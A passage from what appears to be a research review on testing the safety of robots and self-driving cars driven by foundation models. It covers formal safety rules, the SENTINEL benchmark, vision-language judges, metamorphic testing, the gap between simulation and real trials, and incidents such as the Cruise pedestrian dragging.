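| A tea towel ends up beside a lit burner | distance, and whether the burner is on | whenever the burner is on, the towel is at least 50 centimetres away |
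| Medicine ends up where a child can get it | who lives there, what they can reach, what the packet contains | none that suits every home |

A physics simulator computes forces and distances at every step, so a program can turn either into a robustness score by subtraction. The towel rule also depends on whether the burner is on. A simulator stores this as a setting, but in a real kitchen software has to recognise it from a camera image and may get it wrong. Yes/no facts tend to give a search a flat score, but here the score still varies with distance once the burner is on.

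Rules for storing medicine safely are harder to write. A tester could require that medicine be kept above 1.5 metres, which a program can check easily. That works in a home with a toddler, unless the toddler can reach it by climbing on a chair. It is the wrong rule in a home where someone in a wheelchair needs heart tablets within reach at night. A more precise simulator wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the household.

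### Checking rules at three levels

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reusable safety rules for household tasks. Its database labels types of object by risk, so that an oven is a "dangerous appliance" and water is a "liquid". Four experts then wrote rule templates, such as "never put a liquid next to sophisticated electronics". Software fills in the objects present in each scene, so one template can become separate rules for the stove and the washing machine.

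The rules are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that deals with facts that are true or false at each step instead of measured quantities. One of them is

$$G(\text{ON(stove)} \rightarrow F(\text{OFF(stove)})),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". In words, whenever the stove is on, it must be off at some later point. The rule has no deadline, so a robot that leaves the stove on for three hours satisfies it by switching the stove off just before the recording ends. A ten-minute limit would need a simulator that keeps realistic time, and Zhan and colleagues found that current household simulators don't. They therefore left out timed rules, along with hazards such as heat exposure that need detailed physics. SENTINEL covers only what its simulators can represent.

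It checks for safety at three levels:

- **Meaning.** The model under test translates a plain-language rule into LTL, and software checks whether the result is logically equivalent to the experts' formula.
- **Plan.** The model plans a household task, and software checks the planned steps against the rules before anything moves.
- **Trajectory.** The model carries out a task five times in a simulator. Software merges the runs into a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then checks the rules on every branch.

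Checking all three helps locate a fault. In one task, the robot's plan was to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. The plan looked harmless, but the robot caused a collision when it opened the cabinet while holding the bottle.

A revised version of the study includes newer models. The table gives the share of rules that each model translated correctly, then the share of plans and of simulated runs that were both successful and safe.

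| Model | Rules | Plans | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek did best on rules and plans but poorly in simulated runs, so understanding a rule is not enough to make a robot follow it. Some of the drop may come from harder rules and scenes, however. The plans came from 91 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, while the runs came from 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, where the rules also covered physical distances.

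One of those rules requires a lit candle to be at least half a metre from anything flammable. In 100 runs of 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 never finished the task safely. Zhan and colleagues then added a safeguard that puts the candle out when a flammable object comes into view nearby. It helped when a towel was directly in front of the robot, but it failed in most of the tasks, often because the robot was facing the wrong way. Even this distance rule depends on what the person wants, since, as Zhan and colleagues point out, someone may want a lit candle on a table with flammable things on it.

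SENTINEL samples runs but does not search for unsafe ones. Its verdicts are also binary, so they would give an optimizer little guidance. Zhan and colleagues name STL and VLA models as future work.

### From plain language to formulas

Experts can't write a formula for every household, so several groups have tested whether language models can. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) described each of 1,475 LTL formulas in four ways and asked models to recover the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 got 62.8%. On instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 got 48.4% right.

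Accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Software generated them at random, some with as many as 80 parts, so a typical kitchen rule would be easier. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found near-perfect results on most of its requirements, especially those with a clear trigger and response.

On one requirement in that study, however, models often reversed the if-then statement. This mistake is easy to overlook and can make a safety test useless. For example, reversing "if a hand is near, the blade is slow" gives "if the blade is slow, a hand is near". A fast blade passing a hand satisfies the reversed rule. A slow blade in an empty kitchen breaks it, so an optimizer would quickly find such cases and report them as counterexamples.

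The word "unless" causes trouble too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o picked out 98.5% of the basic facts, but it misread an "unless" that meant "until" as a simple negation. In a kitchen, "keep the oven door shut unless the timer rings" normally means the robot may open the door once the timer has rung. Under the misreading, the door must be shut again as soon as the ringing stops, so a robot that takes out the tray after that breaks the rule.

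The more rules a set contains, the more likely it is to include one of these errors. At Opus 4.7's 76% accuracy in SENTINEL, a set of ten rules would be entirely correct only about 7% of the time if errors are independent.

People can catch some of the mistakes. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed grammatical rules to turn each formula back into English, then prompts the user to confirm it. A user who reads "whenever the blade is slow, a hand is near" should notice the mistake. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how much this check improves the results.

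Sometimes a model errs because the English description it was given is wrong. Bayat and colleagues told language models to paraphrase their descriptions without changing the meaning, but human reviewers still rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. The corrections raised the models' average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. Several of the searches over wording also relied on a language model to keep the task the same, so they may have the same problem.

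### Generating the checks step by step

Language models can also write checks as calls to simulator functions, without temporal logic. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction into steps and generates a check for each. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the robot has to open the fridge and pick up the bottle, in either order, then put the bottle inside and close the door.

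In earlier work, the team saw robots drop an object beside a cabinet and then push it in by closing the door. The usual final-state check counts this as a success.

In MANGO, one model drafts the checks, other models review them for gaps, and another accepts or rejects them. In a published example, the draft check for "pick up" tested only whether the object was above a certain height. A reviewing model flagged that an object can be raised without the robot holding it, and the completed check also requires contact with the gripper. On two robot benchmarks, the generated checks found about as many failures as the hand-written ones and also identified which step failed.

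MANGO makes task failure easier to detect, but it does little to identify hazards. Its checks cover whether a bottle reached the fridge, but not what it knocked over on the way. Valle and colleagues assume that the instruction states the relevant constraints, but an open-ended instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" states none.

### Models as judges

A vision-language model can judge a rollout from video, without a formula. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of them successes and half failures. The table shows both kinds of mistake, calculated from the published averages.

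| Task | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini: failures accepted | Gemini: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put one object in another | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put one object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 was usually too strict and Gemini too lenient. The models accepted runs in which the robot had almost finished, or had put a Coke can in the basket instead of a Pepsi. When grading how well the robot moved, they often missed slight collisions and brief losses of control, which matter more for safety than an unfinished task. Their grades matched the reference labels in only 19% to 48% of videos, depending on the model and task. Their stated confidence didn't help identify the mistakes, because it was very high even when the grades were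 wrong.

Both models date from 2025, and VISOR evaluated task success and quality rather than danger. Zhan and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, as a judge of safety. It recognised 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, counting as misses the cases where it named the wrong hazard. In one task, the robot had to heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal spoon. The robot never removed the spoon in three rounds of feedback from the judge, but removed it in the second round with feedback from SENTINEL's formulas.

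Across all tasks, feedback from the formulas improved the rate of safe runs by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% for the judge's feedback. The comparison favours the formulas because they were also used to score the results, so the robot was told exactly which rule it had broken before being tested on that rule again. The experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback works better against hazards that no formula covers, where a tester would most want a model's judgement.

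Model judges are cheap. Saurabh and colleagues paid about three cents per video and waited about seven seconds for each verdict. By comparison, five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour costs $5.

### Comparing related runs

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the runs before and after the change. This way, the tester doesn't have to define a correct run. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tried five changes on five VLA models. The robot's path should stay about the same if the instruction uses a synonym, the light gets brighter or someone adds an irrelevant object. It should change if "pick the apple" becomes "don't pick the apple", and shift by a corresponding amount if the apple moves.

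The evaluation started with 1,864 runs that had passed the simulator's goal check and paired each with five altered versions, giving 9,320 pairs. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres between paths, 1,991 pairs broke only the expected relation, 1,776 failed only the goal check, and 2,519 did both. Two experts described a sample of 192 failures. The goal checks mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the comparisons also caught collisions, unstable movements and needless detours.

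The number of broken relations is a poor measure of how unreliable the robots are. Valle and colleagues also tried tolerances of 10 and 30 centimetres, and chose all three to match roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. If a path is supposed to stay the same, tolerances at those percentiles will flag about 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs, however reliable the robot is. The actual figures were 77%, 48% and 25%. It would be better to set the tolerance by repeating unchanged runs and measuring how much the path varies. Some of the flagged changes may also have been sensible, because the "irrelevant" object stood 10 centimetres from the target and a careful robot might well steer around it.

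A robot can pass every consistency test and still be unsafe, for example by always putting the knife in the toy box. But comparisons can capture some of the context that a fixed rule misses. For example, a tester might tell the robot to put the tablets away in two kitchens that are identical except that one has a high chair. If the tablets end up on the same low shelf in both, the robot has ignored the evidence of a child. The tester doesn't have to decide how high a safe shelf is, but someone still has to think of including the high chair.

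The difference between two paths is also a graded number, so an optimizer could search for the small change that alters the path most. Valle and colleagues tested a set of changes without such a search.

### What a search does to an imperfect judge

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) ran a guided search with two kinds of oracle, exact and approximate. The models under test describe images of a car's interior. Each scene has 19 adjustable features, including the driver's seat belt, the lighting, the luggage and whether there is a baby on board. A genetic algorithm alters and recombines the scenes that the models described worst.

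When the models answered fixed questions, the oracle was exact because the software that drew the scene had data on whether the belt was fastened. The answers had weights that added up to 1. The table shows the share of tests that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed.

| What counts as a failure | Guided search | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Any mistake | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| A score of 0.9 or less | 29.7% | 4.2% |
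| A score of 0.8 or less | 15.2% | 1.5% |

A score of 0.8 could mean that the model got both the seat belt and the baby wrong. Guidance multiplied the rate of mistakes by 1.6 overall and by 10 for these more serious ones, which fits the pattern that guidance helps most when failures are rare.

The models also wrote free captions, for which the oracle was much weaker. It compared each caption with a reference that software had generated from a template, and failed the caption if the two were not similar enough. At similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 1, every test failed under both methods, because a correct caption that is worded differently is rarely that similar to the reference. At a threshold of 0.6, Gemini failed 19.3% of tests under guided search and 4.0% under random testing.

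The threshold of 0.6 looks more reasonable, but a caption can fall below it because the model missed the baby or because it described the garage at length. The optimizer gets the same reward in both cases. Sorokin and colleagues inspected some of the failures and found that the usual causes were missed details and invented facts. The failure rates don't separate wrong captions from unusual ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the fivefold gain came from finding real mistakes.

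A search that optimizes for a judge's ratings makes the judge's errors more common in the results than in the original scenes. Suppose a judge rates danger on a ten-point scale and sometimes mistakes a shiny ladle for a knife. A scene with a ladle near a child's hand gets a high rating, so the search keeps it and tries small changes. Moving the lamp makes the ladle look shinier and raises the rating. After a few hundred rollouts, the search may have collected mostly scenes in which the judge mistook a ladle for a knife.

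This happens even if the errors are random. If a judge rates 1,000 equally safe scenes and its ratings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one point, the search will pick the highest rating, which will be about 3.2 points too high on average. Rating that scene again would correct this kind of error, but it wouldn't help with the ladle, which looks like a knife to the judge every time.

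When a robot rarely fails, false alarms are a problem even before any optimization. If a robot fails 2% of its runs, a judge with GPT-4.1's error rates on object-pickup tasks would flag 17 of the 20 real failures in 1,000 runs, along with 450 successful runs. A reviewer would have to watch 467 videos to find those 17 failures.

Missed hazards are worse than false alarms because they go unnoticed. If the judge overlooks light collisions, it gives good ratings to scenes that cause them, and the optimizer searches elsewhere. Reviewing the counterexamples can't reveal this error because none of them will show a light collision, so the tester also has to review a random sample of the runs that passed.

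A model judge is therefore more useful for picking out suspicious runs than for confirming that they are unsafe. A simulator can confirm a collision or a lit burner from its records, which aren't affected by the judge's visual mistakes. A person still has to check the cases involving the tablets and the high chair.

### Longer tasks, more rules and slower simulators

A task such as "tidy the kitchen" may take half an hour and involve thirty objects, far more than the tabletop tasks in most experiments. SENTINEL gives some evidence of how task length affects safety. When GPT-5 planned from a text description of the scene, it broke no rule in 86.4% of runs on short tasks but in only 10.3% on long ones. With camera images, the rate fell from 87.8% to 41.4%. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, seemed safer on long tasks, with its rate rising from 69.7% to 87.6%, but it finished only 4.8% of them.

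At these rates, one or two random runs of a long task will usually produce a violation. Searching for rarer hazards in long tasks is slow, because each rollout takes longer and a small change to the scene could matter at more moments.

Objects can create new hazards in combination, as a towel and a burner do. Thirty objects form 435 pairs, any of which could be hazardous. SENTINEL's templates produce the rules for known pairs automatically, but to keep its prompts short, the plan-level test leaves out objects that the task doesn't change and that nobody has marked as a safety risk. For example, it can leave peanuts out of the description if the database has no entry for a peanut allergy.

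Checking many rules takes little time. Zhan and colleagues checked 100 rules in about a quarter of a second and 500 in about a second, although the set of 500 included placeholder formulas. Merging 100 runs into one tree reduced the checking time from 18 seconds to less than one. Searching takes much longer. A separate search of 200 one-minute rollouts for each of 100 rules would occupy one simulator for two weeks. Random runs, like those at Volvo, can be used to test all the rules at once.

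VLA simulation remains slow. The metamorphic tests took between 7.5 and 35 seconds each, depending on the model and the computer, and about 61 hours in total. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from runs that a tester already has. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes and gave each cube a suspicion score based on how often failed and successful runs passed through it. They used 96,000 simulated runs of picking up objects to test whether these scores could identify failures in new runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the method would rank the failed one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

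That result is modest, and it dropped when the team applied the scores to a different task. The method also scores complete runs, so it did not reduce the amount of simulation needed in this experiment. Kanwal and colleagues suggest using the suspicious regions to choose new tests, but they have not yet demonstrated this.

A tester could replace the simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. They could then run a VLA model without building a physical simulation of the kitchen. None of the experiments above ran a search this way. The optimizer could also exploit errors in the world model's predictions. If the network sometimes predicts that a cup will pass through a hand, a search for contact will miss that collision, and if it predicts a knife that isn't there, the search may keep returning to it.

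In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) proposed a research agenda that also uses the term "world model", but in a different sense, to mean an explicit record of the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "tablets, on the counter, next to the kettle". Tests, formal proofs and safety monitors would all work from this record. Language models would help write the safety rules, and other software would check them. During use, a monitor would watch the learned controller and switch to a simpler, verified controller if the learned one was about to break a rule.

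The agenda sensibly proposes that when context is missing and a component can't tell whether something is true, it should report "unknown" instead of guessing. A robot with the tablets in its gripper could then stop and ask whether a child lives there. But a component can only mark this as unknown if the record already has an entry for children. Zheng and colleagues list writing specifications and the accuracy of such records among the open research problems.

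## What physical trials and incidents show

Nearly every counterexample described so far exists only in a simulator. Robot researchers have seldom checked whether a real machine would do the same thing in the same scene. The most direct check used a self-driving car and a dummy pedestrian.

### A simulated pedestrian and a real test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a digital copy of a test track in California and ran the self-driving software Apollo in it. The simulated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates and walks on. The delay before the pedestrian starts, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation could vary. The safety rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and was written in a formal language similar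 to STL. The robustness score was the smallest distance between the two centres, in metres, minus 2.5.

The team calls this falsification, although the software drew the cases at random rather than using earlier scores to choose them. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. The researchers picked seven cases from a plot of the scores and ran them 23 times with a real car and a motor-driven dummy.

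| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with passing cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Both simulated failures recurred on the track, and cases that had failed in simulation broke the rule there about nine times as often as cases that had passed. This result is encouraging, but it rests on two counterexamples. The simulator also produced failures in which the pedestrian started late, but the team left them out because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Nobody knows whether those failures would have occurred on the track.

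In the unsafe run among the "passed" cases, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, although it had stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation. That simulated distance was greater than in one of the cases the team considered clearly safe. The researchers had labelled this case marginal because neighbouring cases failed, and those failures were a better warning than its own score. This is only one run, but it suggests that testers should look at nearby cases when they choose which simulated passes to check on hardware.

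Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment. For example, the dummy had to be started by hand when a countdown ended. To remove such errors, the team put the timings measured in four track runs into the simulator and ran each case five more times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. On a measure of the worst mismatch in position or timing, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same case.

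The simulated scores cannot support a guarantee about the real car on the track, because there were mismatches of 5 or more between its simulated and real paths and none of the seven cases scored above 3.5. If the car were known to stay within a metre of its simulated path, a score comfortably above 1 could support such a guarantee.

Judging from the track recordings, the unsafe behaviour had several causes. In four of the six unsafe runs, the software kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team analysed causes only for the track runs, so a case that failed in both places may have failed for a different reason in each.

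Physical testing also took far more work. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs, which comes to roughly two and a half hours of labour per run.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three kinds of test that involve simulation. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with simulated surroundings, reproduced real failures best. A robot tester could do something similar by adding a virtual hand to a real arm's camera images, so that the arm would move under real physics without endangering anyone. Partial transfer from simulation to reality remains a concern in driving research, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

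### Agreement on average success

Researchers who work on robot arms have mostly asked whether a simulator ranks models in the same order as the real world. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. It also introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

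$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|.$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of model $i$, and $j$ runs over the models that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to $i$. If there are no such models, the term for $i$ is zero. Suppose three models succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on the real arm. A simulator that swaps the last two gets an MMRV of about 0.03, and one that swaps the first two gets about 0.13.

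SIMPLER did less well on newer models. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real rollouts of five VLA models. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the real arm and 0 means no relation, SIMPLER averaged 0.40, VLA-Arena 0.58 and REALM 0.70. The real rankings were also noisy, because each combination of model, task and type of change had only five rollouts.

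That study also measured which changes reduced the models' performance most, which matters more for a search. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by a changed layout. In VLA-Arena, a changed layout had by far the largest effect, and unfamiliar objects had a much smaller one. An optimizer that could vary both in VLA-Arena would tend to concentrate on layouts and neglect unfamiliar objects, the bigger weakness on the real arm.

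A simulator can also rank models correctly when its failure rates are far from the real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the VLA model π0 stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real runs but only 34% of simulated ones. GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 40% of real runs and 0% of simulated ones. The MMRV, a measure of ranking error, was zero on this task, the best possible value, even though π0 never failed in the real trials as it did in simulation. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation correctly identified the better of two models in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points.

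### Agreement on individual runs

A falsification search returns particular scenes, so the tester needs to know whether the same scene has the same outcome on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides the data to check this for task failure. Four VLA models and an LLM agent that uses one of them for grasping each attempted 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on a cheap real arm. The five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm. The table shows the outcomes of the 225 pairs of runs, which were calculated from the published totals.

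| | Real arm succeeded | Real arm failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation succeeded | 69 | 57 |
| Simulation failed | 10 | 89 |

When a simulated run failed, the real one also failed 90% of the time. The real arm failed in 65% of all runs, so a simulated failure raised the chance of a real one by 25 percentage points. Simulated successes were much less reliable, since 45% of them failed on the real arm. The simulator missed 57 of the 146 real failures.

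Much of the error came from the plastic bin, which was far lighter in reality than in simulation, so the real robots pushed it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of the nine real ones. Searching over object positions in simulation would not have found this weakness, because the simulated bin was too heavy to push.

No published robot study appears to contain such a table for unsafe behaviour. The real-arm trials of RedVLA and Q-DEG (Zhao and colleagues' search over scenes) did not replay scenes that an optimizer had found. Srikanth and colleagues tried four instructions from Q-DIG, their search over wordings, on a real arm, but they counted task failures rather than unsafe behaviour.

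### Edited photographs and generated video

Building a physics simulation of every kitchen is slow, so some researchers edit camera images instead. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to change one thing, such as the lighting or table height, in images from the start of ordinary robot runs. They measured how far each edited image was from ordinary images, as represented by the robot's own neural network. The predicted success rate was the share of images whose distance stayed below a threshold, which they set so that the prediction matched the actual success rate in ordinary scenes.

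More than 500 real grasping trials under 12 conditions tested the predictions for two robot controllers, neither of them a VLA model. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower success rates much more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, the new height cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

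However, the trials counted successful grasps, not how close the arm came to the person, so a condition with no effect on success could still be the most dangerous of the twelve. The method also uses only the first moment of each run, so it can't detect a collision later in the run. It also misses changes that a camera can't see, such as a heavier object.

A video generator can simulate the movement as well. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. A VLA model responds to the generated images with new movements, and this repeats for eight seconds. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The system ranked eight versions of a VLA model accurately, but its predicted success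 rates were too low.

The team then edited hazards into the scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These are among the clearest published cases of a VLA model repeating a simulated unsafe act on hardware. The team doesn't report how many scenes it tried or how many predicted behaviours did not recur on the real robot, so the examples don't give a transfer rate. The team used other models to generate and filter the scenes, rather than an optimizer guided by a safety score.

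Video generators have errors of their own. In one of the team's examples, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Some video generators also understate the sudden failures that a search is meant to find. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators on pairs of similar scenes between which a robot's success rate changed sharply. The generated videos understated the change in 95% of the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four generators predicted an improvement, one no change and two a fall of 20 percentage points.

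Agreement on success rates was also a poor guide to how the robots failed. The generator with the best correlation on success rates, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 on the stage of the task at which each robot model failed. Repeating the runs in the reference simulator gave correlations of 0.94 on success rates and 0.90 on failure stage, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that released generators often predicted success for movements that had failed when a robot carried them out. In tests on a physical arm, when the generator had trained only on successful examples, 90% of its predictions for failed movements looked like successes. Adding failures to the training data reduced this to 33%.

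### False alarms that an optimizer seeks out

An optimizer can exploit errors in a simulator, just as it can exploit a judge's mistakes. Suppose the simulated friction is wrong in one corner of the counter, so a knife slips out of the gripper there and slides towards a hand. The search may find dozens of violations in that corner, all caused by the friction error.

Random sampling doesn't favour cases where the simulator is wrong, and the team took both failing cases from the main cluster of failures. The 5-in-8 result on the test track may therefore be better than an optimizer would achieve.

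Rerunning the simulation removes some false alarms. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a search-based driving study, 53 of 412 alarms disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs and took the median. Most of them came from a simulator that gave different results for the same input. But reruns would not remove false alarms caused by the friction error, which is the same every time. A tester could instead replay the violation in a different physics engine, or with friction varied over a plausible range, before trying it on hardware.

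Other false alarms come from the test case itself. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) calls failures "spurious" when the inputs that cause them break the system's assumptions about its environment, as when an optimizer puts a hand inside a kettle. It proposes learning rules that describe when the system fails, then having people who know the system check whether those conditions are realistic. An engineer can review one rule about hands inside solid objects faster than 200 separate counterexamples.

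Testers can also correct a simulator's average error. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that uses a few matched real and simulated trials to estimate the error, then adjusts the results of many more simulated trials. The method needs 20–25% fewer real trials than testing on hardware alone. The correction holds only for the models and conditions in the matched trials, which limits its use in a search that moves towards unusual scenes.

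### Hazards the simulator leaves out

*Physical AI* also gives an example of the opposite error. A robot has trouble with a real drawer, so engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily. The simulated drawer lacks the real one's soft-close damper and catch, which the engineers discover only when they pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper.

Harm to people is harder to simulate than the motion of a drawer. Every object in Hickok's simulator is rigid, so a simulated hand could register the force of a gripper, but not whether the gripper bruised a finger or a blade cut the skin. Without a model of liquids, a tester has to infer a spill from the tilt of a cup. Real parts also wear out, so a gripper pad worn smooth after a year may drop a glass that the simulator's new pad would hold.

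Many tests also leave out people's reactions. Fremont and colleagues' dummy walked in a straight line, paused and walked on, whatever the car did. A real pedestrian might jump back or freeze. In the kitchen, someone who sees a knife coming might pull their hand away or grab the robot's arm. A tester can let the search vary these reactions, but only the ones the tester has thought of.

Replaying counterexamples on hardware can't reveal any of these gaps, because a hazard missing from the simulation never produces a counterexample. Testers also need to replay some scenes that passed in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did, and to compare their simulations with past accidents.

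### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 6 metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the events from the published report of an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic when a human driver in another lane hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the taxi. After hitting her, the taxi did not detect that she was underneath and began a manoeuvre intended to leave it in a safer position. She survived with severe injuries.

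*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the taxi could have avoided the initial impact in several ways. Its software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. When the taxi started moving again, the software no longer took into account that it had just run over someone.

None of the test set-ups described so far includes a person already trapped against the machine when it chooses its next movement, which is the situation that led to the dragging. Fremont and colleagues could make their pedestrian start late or hesitate longer, but no setting of their three numbers puts the pedestrian under the car. A typical falsification search would also have ended at the first violation, in this case the impact, without simulating what the car did next. Adaptive stress testing, which favours likely events, would probably have ranked such an unusual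 chain of events low.

The missing rule is easy to write in hindsight. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. A checkable version might let the car move at most 10 centimetres between stopping and someone confirming that the way is clear. The score would be 0.1 minus the distance moved in metres, or about −6 for the Cruise taxi. An optimizer could then vary where the person lies, provided each rollout continues after the impact.

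Household robots could have the same problem. Suppose an arm traps someone's sleeve against the counter, detects a fault and returns to its resting position. That is usually a sensible response, but here it pulls the person along. A search that stops when the arm first touches the sleeve would miss this.

### Injuries involving robots

As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable public investigation of a foundation-model robot. Press reports from 2026 describe humanoid robots hitting children, but nothing in them shows that a foundation model was controlling the robots.

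*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes an incident at a martial arts show in an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region. A kindergarten boy leaned in close to a Unitree G1 humanoid, and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. In March, a G1 had injured another child in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance. Lim describes shows of this kind as displays of programmed moves, so the incidents provide little evidence about LLM planners or VLA models.

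Physical trials and incidents show what a test scene should contain. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". A test that checked whether the robot completed its routine could therefore have recorded a success. Even random testing would probably find the kick quickly if a simulated child could walk up to the robot from any direction, but no optimizer could find it on an empty stage. Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people, and none of RedVLA's listed violations involves a person.

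The lack of reported injuries from foundation-model robots is weak evidence that they are safe. News coverage favours public and spectacular events. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026), for example, describes a robot that hit a wall and threw out sparks while training for a competition. A bruised hand in a private kitchen is unlikely to make the news. Companies may also withhold information. Cruise did not volunteer that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, although its remote assistance staff seem to have known almost immediately.

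*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. For testers, the most useful incident record would include the instruction, the software version, the camera images, and the robot's movements before and after contact, so that they could rebuild the scene and start a search from it.
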